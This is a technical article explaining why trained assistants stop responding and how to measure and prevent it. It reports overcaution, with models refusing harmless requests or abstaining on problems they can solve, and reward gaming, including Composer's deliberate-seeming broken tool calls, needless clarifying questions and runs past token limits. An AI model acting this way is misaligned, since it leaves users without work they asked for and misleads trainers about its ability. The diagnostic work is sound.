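# Fine-tuned assistants that stop responding: causes in training and the regularisation that prevents it

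## What it means for a trained assistant to stop responding

In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained a small language model on school mathematics problems. The model received one point for a right answer, nothing for "I don't know" and a heavy penalty for a wrong answer. After 100 training steps in both runs at that penalty, it replied "I don't know" to at least 99% of 500 new problems, including every one it had solved in all eight attempts before training.

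In this field, an assistant is a large language model that a developer has trained further to carry out people's requests. This training mostly makes the model more useful, but sometimes the model learns to return nothing, refuse harmless requests, claim not to know things it can work out, or put the work off. These are all forms of non-response, which means any output that leaves a legitimate, feasible request undone.

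The mathematics model showed no sign of losing ability when it stopped responding, although non-response can look like such a loss. Before training, it was right on about 70% of the problems it answered. On the training problems it still attempted later, it was right 80% of the time in one run and 77% in the other. Some of that gain may come from skipping hard problems, but accuracy would have fallen if the model had forgotten its arithmetic.

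### How a response begins and ends

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes this process as a chain of decisions. The model takes in the prompt and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, which has about 32,000 tokens in the LLaMA models. The software draws one token and adds it to the text. The model then assigns new probabilities based on the prompt and everything written so far. In reinforcement learning, such a model is called a policy, which is a rule that gives a probability to each possible action in each situation. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

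Generation stops when the model picks the end-of-sequence token, an item in its vocabulary that prints nothing, or when the text reaches a length limit. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) describes the usual set-up, in which a reward model scores the sequence only when generation stops.

A model can choose the end-of-sequence token at any position, including the first. If it does so straight after the prompt, the user gets a blank reply. A blank reply takes only that one token, whatever the user asked, while a polite refusal may take perhaps twenty suitable tokens in a row and a good answer several hundred.

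Researchers in machine translation found this problem before today's chat assistants existed. *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) presents a search procedure that always finds a translation model's most probable output. For 51.8% of 2,169 English sentences, the most probable German output was empty. Ordinary decoding, which builds a translation word by word without checking every possible output, never produced an empty translation on the same test. Depending on the method, it missed the most probable output for 58% to 74% of the sentences, including every sentence for which that output was empty.

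*Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs* (Shi, Xiao and Knight, 2020) explains the result with a small calculation. A 20-word translation with an average log-probability of −0.40 per word scores −8.0 in total, a probability of about 1 in 3,000. The empty translation's probability has a single factor and scores −8.94, about 1 in 7,600, so the full translation scores slightly higher. Label smoothing, a common training setting, makes the model slightly less confident at each word, which lowers the average to −0.51. The full translation then scores −10.2, and the empty translation scores higher, at −9.41.

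Shi and colleagues had removed every empty translation from the English-German data used to train these models. They attribute part of the probability that the models still gave to an empty translation to the use of one end token for sentences of every length, because learning to stop after 20 words also raises the probability of stopping at the first position. When they gave each sentence length its own end token, the share of German sentences whose best-scoring English translation was empty fell from 52.5% to 2.5%. These percentages do not apply to modern assistants, which are far larger and usually sample their replies instead of searching for the most probable one. But an assistant's empty reply also starts out with a low probability that is never zero, and raising it requires a change at only one position.

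### Four kinds of non-response

An empty turn is a response that ends immediately with no usable content, such as a blank message after a user pastes in a contract and asks for a summary. An over-refusal is a refusal of a harmless request, such as declining to explain how to kill a frozen computer process because the request contains the word "kill". Abstention means declining to answer because the answer is uncertain, and it is unnecessary when the model could have answered, as the mathematics model could. Deferral means putting off work. For example, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the coding model Composer began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits.

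Three of these behaviours are sometimes correct. An assistant should refuse to help with a poisoning. It should abstain when a question has no answer or when it would only be guessing. The training data for *Abstain-R1* (2026) require a model facing an unanswerable question to decline to guess, and then either ask a question that would settle the matter or name the missing information. A clarifying question is right when the request is ambiguous, and Jackson and colleagues want Composer to ask one then. An empty turn has almost no justification, since even a curt refusal tells the user that the assistant won't help.

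A raw count of refusals or "I don't know" answers shows little about whether a model is broken. A model that declines half of all requests may be working correctly if half the requests in the test set should be declined.

### The stages of training

Every assistant begins with pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text. The resulting model can continue almost any passage, but Chaudhari and colleagues point out that continuing text well and serving a user's purpose are different objectives. The later stages of training are meant to make the model serve that purpose.

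In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on prompts paired with example answers, still by predicting the next token. It learns to copy how the answers open, what they contain and where they stop. Preference training uses pairs of responses in which a person or another model has marked one as better. The developer can use these pairs to train a reward model, which scores new responses, or to train the assistant directly, as in direct preference optimization (DPO).

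In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses and a scorer grades them. The scorer may be the reward model just described, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback, or a program, as in *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) defines the latter by its deterministic, rule-based verifier, such as a check of a mathematical answer against the known one. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, says that fine-tuning on examples teaches form, preference tuning teaches taste, and reinforcement learning against a program teaches judgment. Developers commonly use all three in sequence. The open model described in *Olmo 3* (2025) went through supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning.

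Non-response can arise at any of these stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce the refusals in its examples, including the misplaced ones. Preference training favours whatever distinguishes the preferred responses from the rejected ones, which may be something no annotator had in mind. In reinforcement learning, the model can learn non-response without being shown an example, if it produces one by chance and that response scores above average.

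### How reinforcement learning strengthens a reply

The loop is simple in outline. As Lambert describes it in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the policy generates responses to the training prompts, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the model's weights on the strength of the scores. The rule behind the adjustment is the policy gradient:

∇J(θ) = E[ Σₜ A · ∇ log π(oₜ | c, o₁ … oₜ₋₁) ]

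Here J(θ) is the average reward that a model with weights θ earns, and π(oₜ | c, o₁ … oₜ₋₁) is the probability it gives to token oₜ after the prompt c and the tokens before it. ∇ is the direction to move the weights to raise the quantity that follows it, and E is an average over sampled responses. A is the advantage, which measures how much better the response scored than some baseline. Lambert describes the formula roughly as finding, for each token, the direction that makes it more likely, then scaling that direction by how good the outcome was. A positive advantage makes the tokens of a response more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely. Whether the response did what the user wanted affects the update only through the score.

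Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, takes its baseline from the model's own responses. It samples several for the same prompt and compares each with the group. In the RLHF Book's *Lecture 4* the advantage is the response's reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a group of four, under a reward like the one in the mathematics experiment, with a penalty of 9 for a wrong answer:

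| Response | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 1 | 2.75 | 0.65 |
| Right answer | 1 | 2.75 | 0.65 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 1.75 | 0.42 |
| Wrong answer | −9 | −7.25 | −1.72 |

The mean is −1.75 and the standard deviation about 4.2. "I don't know" solved nothing and earned nothing, yet the update makes it more likely, because a single wrong answer has dragged the mean below zero. Each right answer gains more than the abstention does, but the three attempts together average −0.14. (Bottman and Oblomkov leave out the division by the standard deviation. That changes the sizes in such a group but none of the signs.)

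If all four responses say "I don't know", every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the prompt adds nothing to the update. Bottman and Oblomkov derive that, for two competing replies and without the division, the average push on a prompt is proportional to the difference in expected reward times h(1 − h), where h is the probability of one of the replies. The factor h(1 − h) falls from 0.25 at h = 0.5 to about 0.01 at h = 0.99. A model that already abstains almost everywhere therefore gets very little signal to start answering again, even where answering would earn a higher reward.

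The same rule protects a model from learning to stop responding if it rarely declined to answer before training. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that rewarding "I don't know" reduced wrong answers on multiple-choice questions. According to the paper, the reward didn't do so on open-ended questions, mainly because the starting model used the phrase too rarely for training to reinforce it.

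### Why a stock reply spreads

The model uses the same weights for every prompt, so an update computed on one prompt also changes the responses to others. Making a correct solution to a train timetable problem more likely may improve the model's arithmetic generally, but it does not make the model give that solution to unrelated questions, because the solution is a long string that fits only that problem. "I don't know" or an immediate end-of-sequence token can follow any question, so making either more likely on some prompts can make it more likely on all of them.

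Bottman and Oblomkov measured this kind of spread for one-word verdicts. To a first approximation, how much an update on one prompt affects another depends on how closely the two prompts' gradients align. In one task, the model had to say whether a statement could be derived from given rules. Updating the starting model on derivable cases moved its verdict on underivable cases about as far as updating it on underivable cases did (the ratio was 1.03), almost as if the model had a single verdict setting shared by all cases.

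A coding model was also trained to find bugs, in one run using only programs that contained them. Before training, it called 80% of correct programs correct. After 30 steps it called none of them correct, although no correct program had appeared in that training. This is a single run, and nobody took the gradient measurement for abstention. Still, the mathematics result fits the pattern well. On a problem that the model always solves, answering earns 1 and abstaining earns 0, so training on easy problems should favour answering. The abstention in the mathematics result therefore most likely came from the harder problems.

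Short replies are also easier to make more likely. A four-token reply has fewer token choices for training to shift than a 200-token answer, and fewer places for an error. The version of GRPO in the RLHF Book's *Lecture 4* also averages over the tokens of each response, so with equal advantages, each token of the four-token reply carries 50 times the weight of a token in the 200-token answer. Small models sometimes drift towards short replies. *Reasoning Under 1 Billion* (2025) describes reinforcement learning runs in which responses shrank to as few as 10 tokens. In one run, a reward for integer answers rose sharply while the length fell, as the model moved towards printing little more than a few digits.

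### What regularisation means here

Regularisation is any added term or rule that keeps training from driving a model's outputs to a degenerate extreme. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) shows why reinforcement learning needs it. If training only maximises expected reward, the best policy puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring sequence, or splits it among several that tie. Korbak and colleagues stress that this happens even when the reward captures human preferences perfectly, because the objective does not reward keeping the original model's variety.

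This argument treats a model as a source of whole texts, with no prompt. An assistant has a best response for each prompt, and those responses could all be different and all be good. Reward maximisation alone therefore explains why responses to a given prompt lose variety, but not why a model gives the same response to every prompt. That happens only if the reward favours a stock reply on enough prompts and training on those prompts makes the reply more likely on the rest.

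A regulariser counteracts the concentration without changing the scores. The most familiar one, the KL penalty, discourages the policy from moving away from a frozen copy of the starting model. Bottman and Oblomkov trained their mathematics model with a KL penalty coefficient of 0.001, but this did not prevent the collapse.

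## Telling the kinds of non-response apart and measuring them

A blank reply can come from the trained weights or from the software around them. Anyone diagnosing non-response should check the software first, because changing a setting is far easier than retraining. It isn't worth measuring how often the model itself fails to respond, or asking whether it could have responded, until that check is done.

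### Causes outside the weights

Commercial APIs usually return a code with each response that records why generation ended. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* lists seven codes for Claude models. The code is "end_turn" if the model finished by itself, "max_tokens" if the response reached the caller's length limit, and "refusal" if a safety classifier stopped it. A blank reply can carry any of these codes, but it suggests a problem with the weights only when the model itself ended the turn. Developers who run their own models can get the same information by logging whether the last token was the end-of-sequence token.

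Reasoning models often reach the length limit before they show any text, because the limit also counts the hidden reasoning they write first. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* warns that a developer can pay for a response that contains no visible text, and recommends starting with at least 25,000 tokens in reserve. In *Regression bug in 2.5 family*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a user set a limit of 100 tokens for Gemini 2.5 Pro and got back an empty string. The user reported this as a bug, but the stop code was "MAX_TOKENS", which means the response had reached the limit.

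In *GlobeBench* (2026), a test of how well language models simulate environments, 20 models produced no usable response to 3,786 of 32,640 requests (11.6%), but only one of these failures was clearly an empty turn. Provider refusals accounted for 3,696, all from four Claude models. Another 86 used up the budget of 65,536 tokens. Of the last four, two had no stop code, one ended in a provider error, and one, the empty turn, ended normally but contained only blank lines. The evaluators repeated the failed requests with the same token budget, so it is unknown whether the 86 would have produced an answer with a larger one.

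A safety classifier is a separate filter that can block a request whatever the main model would have replied. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a blocked request returns a successful response with the code "refusal", usually a policy category such as "cyber" or "bio", and no content if the block comes before any output. The classifier can also stop a response partway through, and harmless security or life-science work can trigger it. Anthropic warns that monitoring only error rates will miss these blocks. The model's own refusals are returned as ordinary text, according to an older version of the documentation. Counting "refusal" codes therefore measures only the classifier's blocks, and finding the model's own refusals requires reading its replies.

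Automatic fallback can hide both. If a developer switches it on, another model may answer the blocked request, and Anthropic may send later turns of that conversation straight to the second model for about an hour. An evaluator should turn fallback off or check the model name in each response.

How to handle blocked requests depends on whether the evaluator is judging a product or a training run. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), a test of mental-health conversations, kept empty responses that carried a refusal code and retried only those caused by transport failures, because retrying until a model complies would misrepresent the deployed product. That approach suits judging a product, but someone judging a training run needs to separate the causes of failure. *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), a test of literary and linguistic analysis, scored 860 failed responses out of 36,227 as zero. Safety guardrails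 caused 47 of these failures, all from Claude Fable 5. Another 757 came from a Ministral model whose records held token identifiers but no readable answer, a problem that retraining the model to refuse less would not fix.

### Messages that invite an empty turn

Non-responses caused by formatting are harder to tell apart from those caused by the weights. Anthropic documents responses of two or three tokens, with no content and the code "end_turn", which occur mostly after tool results. A tool result is the output of a program that the model has called, such as a calculator. One cause is that developers add text immediately after that output. The conversation then shows the user speaking after every tool call, and the model follows this pattern by ending its turn. Another cause is sending the model's finished response back to it with nothing added.

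To fix blank replies, Anthropic advises developers to send the tool result alone. If that fails, it suggests adding a new user message such as "Please continue" as a last resort. Repeating the request unchanged won't help.

Other providers' models show similar failures, with different remedies. DeepSeek's *JSON Output* says that its structured-output mode may occasionally return empty content and suggests changing the prompt, but gives no cause. In *Gemini 2.5 Pro with empty response.text*, a thread on Google's forum, a developer describes empty Gemini replies after tool results and found that adding a text hint to the result largely prevented them. This is only one user's report, but it is close to the opposite of Anthropic's advice, which suggests that the right format depends on how each model was trained. In another thread, *MALFORMED_FUNCTION_CALL finish reason happens too frequently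 with vertex AI*, a developer reports that malformed tool calls fell from about 15% to 2% after adding a one-line instruction to escape special characters. Those calls also leave the content field empty, but they have their own stop code.

A faulty test can also produce refusals. *Do Stop Me Now* (2025) removed the text that some ordinary instructions referred to, leaving prompts such as "Translate the sentence below into Japanese" with no sentence below. The models' replies then resembled refusals, which was correct because the text they needed was missing. When a model is still being trained, the evaluation may also use a different chat template (the fixed markup around each turn) from the one used in training. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes many format errors at evaluation and none during training as a telltale sign of this mismatch.

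### Five measures

When these causes are out of the way, the remaining non-responses need separate counts, because one total would hide which kind is growing.

| Measure | How to calculate it | What it detects |
|---|---|---|
| Empty-turn rate | Blank replies that the model ended itself, divided by requests that reached the model and did not hit a length limit | Empty turns |
| Refusal rate on harmless prompts | Refusals divided by harmless prompts | Over-refusal |
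| Coverage | Questions answered divided by questions asked | Unneeded abstention |
| Completed-action rate | Tasks in which the model carried out the requested action, divided by feasible tasks | Deferral and abandoned tool use |
| First-position probability | Probability of an end-of-sequence or refusal token immediately after the prompt | A drift towards stopping, before it shows in samples |

Coverage is hard to interpret without accuracy, and accuracy can rise simply because the model skips hard questions. Bottman and Oblomkov checked for this in their mathematics experiment by looking at two runs with a much lighter penalty for wrong answers, in which the model hardly abstained. Accuracy on answered problems still rose, from 0.71 to 0.79 in one run and from 0.73 to 0.79 in the other, so the gain came from learning rather than from skipping hard problems.

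For agents, which work through a task with tools, the measured refusal rate depends on the counting rule as much as on the behaviour. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), an evaluation of security agents, counts a turn as a refusal if it contains text, calls no tool and matches a list of apology or inability phrases, or if the provider reports a content filter. A blank turn matches no phrase, so it needs a separate count. On one of the two task sets, only failed attempts can count as refusals, while on the other any matching turn counts, so an attempt can be a refusal and still earn points. A completed-action rate avoids this problem because it records only whether the work got done.

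First-position probability is the most sensitive of the five measures. It comes from the model's output distribution, without sampling, so it can show a rise from one in a million to one in ten thousand that a few hundred test replies would almost certainly miss. *SDialog* (2025), a toolkit for studying dialogue models, compared first tokens in an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The token "I", as in "I can't", had an average probability of 0.95 on harmful requests, while the most likely token on harmless ones was "Here", at 0.26.

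Many helpful replies also start with the token "I", so a rise in its probability is a reason to read samples, not proof of over-refusal. Some refusals also start later. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) found that models gave some requested content before declining in 31 of 8,512 refusals (0.36%), which is rare enough to ignore in most tests. Reasoning models need a second measurement at the point where the reasoning ends. In *Gemini 3 Pro Preview returns 0 text parts*, a user logged a normal stop after about 1,700 tokens of reasoning with no answer, which a check of the first token would have missed.

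### Deciding what counts as a refusal

Grading thousands of responses requires a program and a written definition for it to apply, and papers define refusal differently. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) counts a response as a refusal if the assistant says anywhere in it that it cannot, will not or may not do the task, even if it then does the task. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) also counts an on-topic reply to a harmful request if the reply leaves out the usable specifics. The first rule would not count that reply, because the assistant never says any of these things. The second paper labels a request for missing information as ambiguous. A measure of non-response should give clarifying questions their own label, because deferrals would otherwise be counted under another category.

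The grader that needs the least compute searches for stock phrases such as "I cannot". It gives the same result every time, but it misses any wording not on its list. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) reports that its original pattern missed refusals typed with a curly apostrophe. The repaired version also flags any response under 50 characters, so it would wrongly flag complete arithmetic answers, which may be only two digits long.

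The share of refusals that a phrase list misses varies widely between models. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) compared graders with human labels on 50 responses. Phrase matching had no false positives but caught only 36% of the refusals, while a classifier model caught 84%. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found a much smaller gap on the 450 prompts of XSTest, a set of safe prompts and unsafe counterparts. Phrase matching agreed with the human consensus on 90.0% of responses, and the classifier WildGuard agreed on 96.3%. In *The Tokens Strike Back* (2026), one model's refusal rate on unsafe XSTest prompts was 53.5% when measured by a search of opening phrases and 97.5% when measured by WildGuard. A 44-point difference between graders would exceed the effect of most training changes, so two refusal rates are comparable only if the same grader produced both.

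Classifier models can also mismeasure non-response. A harm classifier judges whether a response is dangerous, so it may not flag a refusal as unusual, and a response it rates as safe isn't necessarily a refusal. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) found that the harm classifier LlamaGuard-3 usually reported less over-refusal in fine-tuned models than phrase matching did. *RefusalBench* (2026) describes a worse failure. One of its graders labelled 58.1% of responses "non-responsive", while two others gave that label to 17.3% and 10.5% of the same responses. When the researchers read the responses, they found long technical answers that the first grader had mislabelled.

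Even a good grader can overstate the refusal rate when refusals are rare. The best of seven graders in *Which Words a Model Fears* caught 95.9% of refusals and correctly passed 94.2% of other responses. If a model refuses 2% of harmless prompts, this grader would correctly flag 1.9% of all responses (0.959 × 2%) and wrongly flag another 5.7% (0.058 × 98%). The measured rate would be 7.6%, nearly four times the true one, and three in four flagged responses would be false alarms. Evaluators can estimate the true rate from the measured one if they know the grader's error rates on similar prompts, or they can read the flagged responses. Some responses will still be hard to classify. The human annotators in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* disagreed with each other on about 11% of responses, mostly clarifying questions and partial help.

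### How many trials are enough

Suppose a developer sends a model 300 prompts and gets no empty turns. If the true rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.0099. So the test rules out rates above about 1% at 95% confidence, and a rate just below 1% remains possible. At 10,000 requests a day, that could still mean almost 100 blank replies daily. The general shortcut is to divide three by the number of trials:

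| Trials with no empty turn | Highest true rate still plausible (95%, one-sided) |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The calculation assumes independent trials. Thirty prompts sampled ten times each give 300 responses but much less information than 300 different prompts, because one prompt may trigger the failure nearly every time and another never. Adding prompts is therefore better than taking more samples of each. The prompts should also resemble real use, because 3,000 single questions will not detect a failure that occurs only after tool results.

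Comparing two checkpoints (saved stages of a training run) takes more data than developers might expect. If one checkpoint refuses 5 of 250 harmless prompts and the next refuses 10, the rate doubles from 2% to 4%, but the 95% confidence intervals overlap, at about 0.7% to 4.6% for the earlier checkpoint and 2% to 7% for the later one. Looking at which prompts changed helps, but even if the later checkpoint refuses the same five prompts and five new ones, chance would produce a split that uneven about 6% of the time. Verma reports that one evaluation's ranking of models changed when the sample grew from 36 to 500.

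### The forced-answer test

Coverage can fall because the model can no longer answer or because it still can but doesn't. Accuracy on the questions it still attempts cannot distinguish the two, because the model selects those questions. A forced-answer test removes this selection by requiring an answer to every question.

Before training, the developer picks questions that the starting model answers reliably. At later checkpoints, the developer forces the model to answer all of them, either by blocking the tokens that open a refusal or by writing the first words of an answer for the model to continue. The developer must also test the starting model this way, since an unnatural opening can itself cause mistakes. If the score is unchanged, training has altered only the model's willingness to answer, and the repair should target the reward or the data that favour declining. If the score has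 fallen, the model has also lost ability, and forcing it to answer would bring back wrong answers.

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, drew 256 forced answers per question from a small model that had almost stopped answering, and 94% to 97% were correct. With that many answers, they could also put a lower confidence bound on each question instead of relying on the average. Forcing is simple in their set-up because the first token is always either an answer marker or a refusal marker. Free-form refusals have no such fixed point, and a model that reasons first may commit to declining long before the visible reply. In that case the developer also has to replace the end of the reasoning, a bigger intervention with a less certain result.

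The same method works for empty turns. Blocking the end-of-sequence token for the first few positions shows whether the model can still produce a good answer. For an agent, the equivalent test is to supply the opening of a tool call and see whether the model completes it correctly.

### Training curves that mislead

Mean reward can rise throughout a collapse. Take a reward of 1 for a right answer, −4.5 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, which Che and colleagues used in a simulation with easy questions that the model gets right 90% of the time and hard ones that it gets right 20% of the time. With equal numbers of each, the three possible policies earn:

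| Policy | Coverage | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 100% | −1.475 |
| Answer nothing | 0% | 0 |
| Answer only the easy questions | 50% | 0.225 |

When a model goes from answering everything to answering nothing, its mean reward rises by almost 1.5 points. It ends up only 0.225 below the best policy, and the reward curve doesn't show that gap. A curve that levels off at exactly the reward for abstaining is one warning sign. Logging the shares of right, wrong, abstaining and empty responses separately would show the collapse within a few steps.

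The loss curve is even less useful. In GRPO, the advantages within a group sum to zero by construction, so the reward part of the loss can stay near zero during healthy training. It also stays there when identical rewards cancel the update, as in a group where every response is "I don't know". If a model abstains 99% of the time, 92% of its groups of eight will contain only abstentions. Groups with eight right answers give the same zero, so it is more useful to track the share of groups with identical rewards, along with what those rewards were. Some training code discards such groups and samples new ones. In that case, the developer should count them before filtering, because the remaining groups make coverage look better than it is.

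Verma describes a run in which the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell, and advises checking each component of the reward and auditing the model's behaviour when this happens. When the reward stays at zero, Verma advises looking first at the variation within groups and at the program that extracts the answer, which may fail to recognise correct ones. The book is self-published and covers one practitioner's runs on a small number of GPUs, so it cannot show how common these failures are, but the checks take little enough work to be worth adopting.

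### From symptom to next check

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Blank reply with a token-limit code | Hidden reasoning used the whole budget | Raise the limit and repeat the same prompts |
| Blank reply with a "refusal" or content-filter code | A separate safety classifier | Read the category and count these apart from the model's own refusals |
| Reply of two or three tokens after a tool result, with a normal stop code | Extra text after the result, or a finished turn sent back | Send the result alone; if blanks persist, inspect the tool-use training |
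| Blank reply to a plain, correctly formatted prompt, with a normal stop code | Training has made an early end-of-sequence token more likely | Compare its first-position probability with the starting model's |
| Refusals of harmless prompts, confirmed by reading them | Misplaced refusals in the training data, or a reward that favours caution | Run the same prompts on the checkpoint from each training stage |
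| Coverage falls, forced-answer accuracy holds | The reward or data favour declining | Calculate what answering and abstaining earn on easy and hard questions |
| Coverage and forced-answer accuracy both fall | Lost ability | Find the last checkpoint that still passes the forced test |
| More clarifying questions, fewer completed actions | The reward penalises bad work more than delay | Read the questions and count those that the prompt already answers |
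| Mean reward rises, coverage falls | Abstentions are replacing wrong answers | Plot the share of each outcome separately |
| Loss near zero, reward flat | Every response in most groups earns the same reward | Count those groups and read what they contain |
| Format errors at evaluation, none in training | Different chat templates | Print the full prompt from both and compare them |
| One grader reports far more silence than another | Grader failure | Read a sample of the responses on which they differ |

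## Rewards that make not answering the safest choice

When a model can still do a task but no longer tries, the reward may be paying it to stop. Training favours non-response on a prompt when non-response earns more than an attempt earns on average. If the model's attempts succeed with probability p, the condition is:

r₀ > p · r₊ + (1 − p) · r₋

If a model earns +1 for success, −1 for failure and 0 for making no attempt, an attempt with a 30% chance of success earns 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average, which is worse than doing nothing. With a 70% chance, an attempt earns +0.4 on average, so trying is better. The break-even success rate is (r₀ − r₋) / (r₊ − r₋), where r₀ is the reward for making no attempt, r₊ the reward for success and r₋ the reward for failure. With these rewards, it is 50%.

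Multiplying every reward by ten doesn't change the break-even rate. *MAGE* (2026), a method for training language agents, uses a task reward of 10 for a success, −10 for a failure and 0 for an episode with no clear outcome. Its break-even rate is therefore also 50%, not counting some smaller penalties for invalid actions and long replies.

Sometimes a developer wants the model to hold back. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trained its autocomplete model Tab to show fewer unwanted suggestions. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) gives a simplified example in which an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25 and showing nothing earns 0. Under this reward, the model should show a suggestion only if the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was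 28% higher. Holding back is reasonable for autocomplete, because the user hasn't asked for anything, but it is a poor policy for an assistant asked to fix a bug.

The p in the condition is the model's current success rate, which matters early in training. A model might be able to reach 70% success on a task, but if it starts at 30%, training discourages attempts before it has improved, leaving it fewer attempts to learn from. The same arithmetic applies to rewards that penalise wrong answers but give credit for abstaining, and to harmlessness rewards under which a refusal is always safe.

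### Two escapes in Composer

In March 2026, Jackson and colleagues described how Cursor's coding agent, Composer, had learned to avoid penalties in two ways. Cursor trains Composer on live use. It releases a version to users, turns their responses into rewards, updates the weights and tests the result before releasing it. The cycle takes about five hours.

Cursor's Composer model calls tools to read files and run commands. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid tool call, so those examples never received a negative reward. Composer began to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by keeping those examples and treating them as negative.

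Composer also avoided penalties by asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of the reward depended on its edits, and a question contained no edit to penalise. With a simple reward, such as +1 for a good edit, −1 for a bad one and 0 for none, the model would stop replacing edits with questions once the remaining edits were more likely to succeed than fail. Jackson and colleagues say that because of a quirk in their reward function, the incentive to avoid editing never reversed, so editing rates fell steeply. They noticed the fall through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise editing, but they don't explain the quirk or the change.

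This is the company's own account, and it gives no rate for the broken calls and no before-and-after numbers for either repair. The gains it reports, such as a 2.28% rise in edits that stay in the user's code, come from a test of the whole training method. The training rule can produce broken calls without intent, although Jackson and colleagues describe them as deliberate.

### Why a discarded failure counts as zero

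The simple version of the policy gradient Jain gives for Tab uses the reward in place of the advantage, so a response with a reward of zero adds nothing to the update. Giving a response zero reward therefore has the same effect on the direction of the update as discarding it.

Suppose a model responds 100 times to a task, making 60 real attempts and 40 broken tool calls, and 30% of the real attempts succeed. The attempts earn 18 rewards of +1 and 42 of −1, an average of −0.4. If the developer discards the broken calls, the update makes attempting less likely. Because probabilities must sum to one, broken calls become more likely even though none earned a reward. If the developer instead includes them with a reward of −1, they score worse than the attempts, and the update favours attempting.

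On a task with a 70% success rate, attempts average +0.4, which is better than the reward for a broken call under either rule. Discarding examples with broken calls therefore encourages such calls mainly on hard tasks, which matches what Cursor saw.

Most training code subtracts a baseline from each reward first. A discarded response then counts as if it had earned exactly the baseline, which may be more or less than zero:

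| Treatment of broken calls | What a broken call effectively earns | What an attempt earns at 30% success | Which the update favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discard, no baseline | 0 | −0.4 | Broken call |
| Discard, baseline of 0.2 averaged over many tasks | 0.2 | −0.4 | Broken call |
| Discard, baseline averaged over the remaining attempts at this task | −0.4 | −0.4 | Neither |
| Keep at −1, with any of these baselines | −1 | −0.4 | Attempt |

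Discarding unfinished responses can cause problems even when the update favours neither finished nor unfinished ones. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes training runs on mathematics problems with a limit of about 8,000 tokens. In one run, the developers left responses that hit the limit out of both the baseline and the update. Accuracy rose among the finished responses, but more and more responses hit the limit and overall training accuracy fell. The developers considered this a form of reward hacking, which means raising the score without doing the intended task. A likely explanation is that longer reasoning helped the model get answers right, and running past the limit was not penalised. When the developers kept the unfinished responses and scored them zero, fewer responses hit the limit. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, the models from all the runs were equally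 accurate.

Developers do have a reason to leave out unfinished responses, since penalising them can confuse a model about whether its reasoning was valid (*DAPO*, 2025). The benefit of leaving them out seems to depend on the length limit. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) reports that the benefit shrank at 16,000 tokens and almost vanished at 24,000. Leaving out only some of these responses may not avoid the side effect. In *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026), excluding 30% of the eligible ones made responses grow about as fast as excluding them all.

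It is safer to discard an episode only for reasons the model cannot influence, such as a server crash. The model can influence whether a tool call is valid, whether a reply fits the length limit and whether a turn is void (has neither a complete tool call nor a final answer), so filtering on any of these can let it avoid a penalty by getting the episode discarded.

### Auditing a reward

Before training, a developer can audit the reward by listing every way an episode can end, recording the reward for each, and identifying the endings that avoid the penalty for failure. The list should draw on logs of real episodes as well as the reward code, because timeouts and blank replies may not appear in the code. The recorded rewards should be the values used in the training update, after any filtering.

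Here is an audit of an imaginary coding agent whose reward has no baseline:

| Ending | Reward | Does it escape the penalty? |
|---|---|---|
| Working edit | +1 | It earns no penalty |
| Faulty edit | −1 | No |
| Clarifying question about an ambiguous request | 0 | Yes, and it should |
| Needless clarifying question | 0 | Yes |
| Refusal of a harmless request | 0 | Yes |
| Empty turn | 0 | Yes |
| Broken tool call | Discarded, so 0 | Yes |
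| Reply cut off at the token limit | Discarded, so 0 | Yes |
| Server crash | Discarded, so 0 | Yes, but the model can't cause it |

Each of these ways to avoid answering has a break-even rate of 50%, meaning it earns more reward on average than trying when the model would succeed less than half the time. The developer can compare this rate with the model's measured success rates on the training tasks. If 40% of the tasks fall below it, giving up earns more reward on average than trying on every one of those tasks.

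The audit should include penalties for effort, because they make attempts less rewarding. An attempt with a 55% success rate earns +0.1 on average under this reward, but a 0.2 penalty for tool use lowers that to −0.1. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Learning When Not to Act* that uniform penalties on tool use can also suppress useful exploration. For this reason, *SAAS* (2026), a method for reducing unnecessary searches, trains the model to reason first and penalises searches later.

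Some forms of non-response may earn a positive reward. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), a model learned to exploit a small judge model through tricks including needless clarifying questions. An audit should therefore run real examples of each ending through the scorer.

### Other agents that stopped trying

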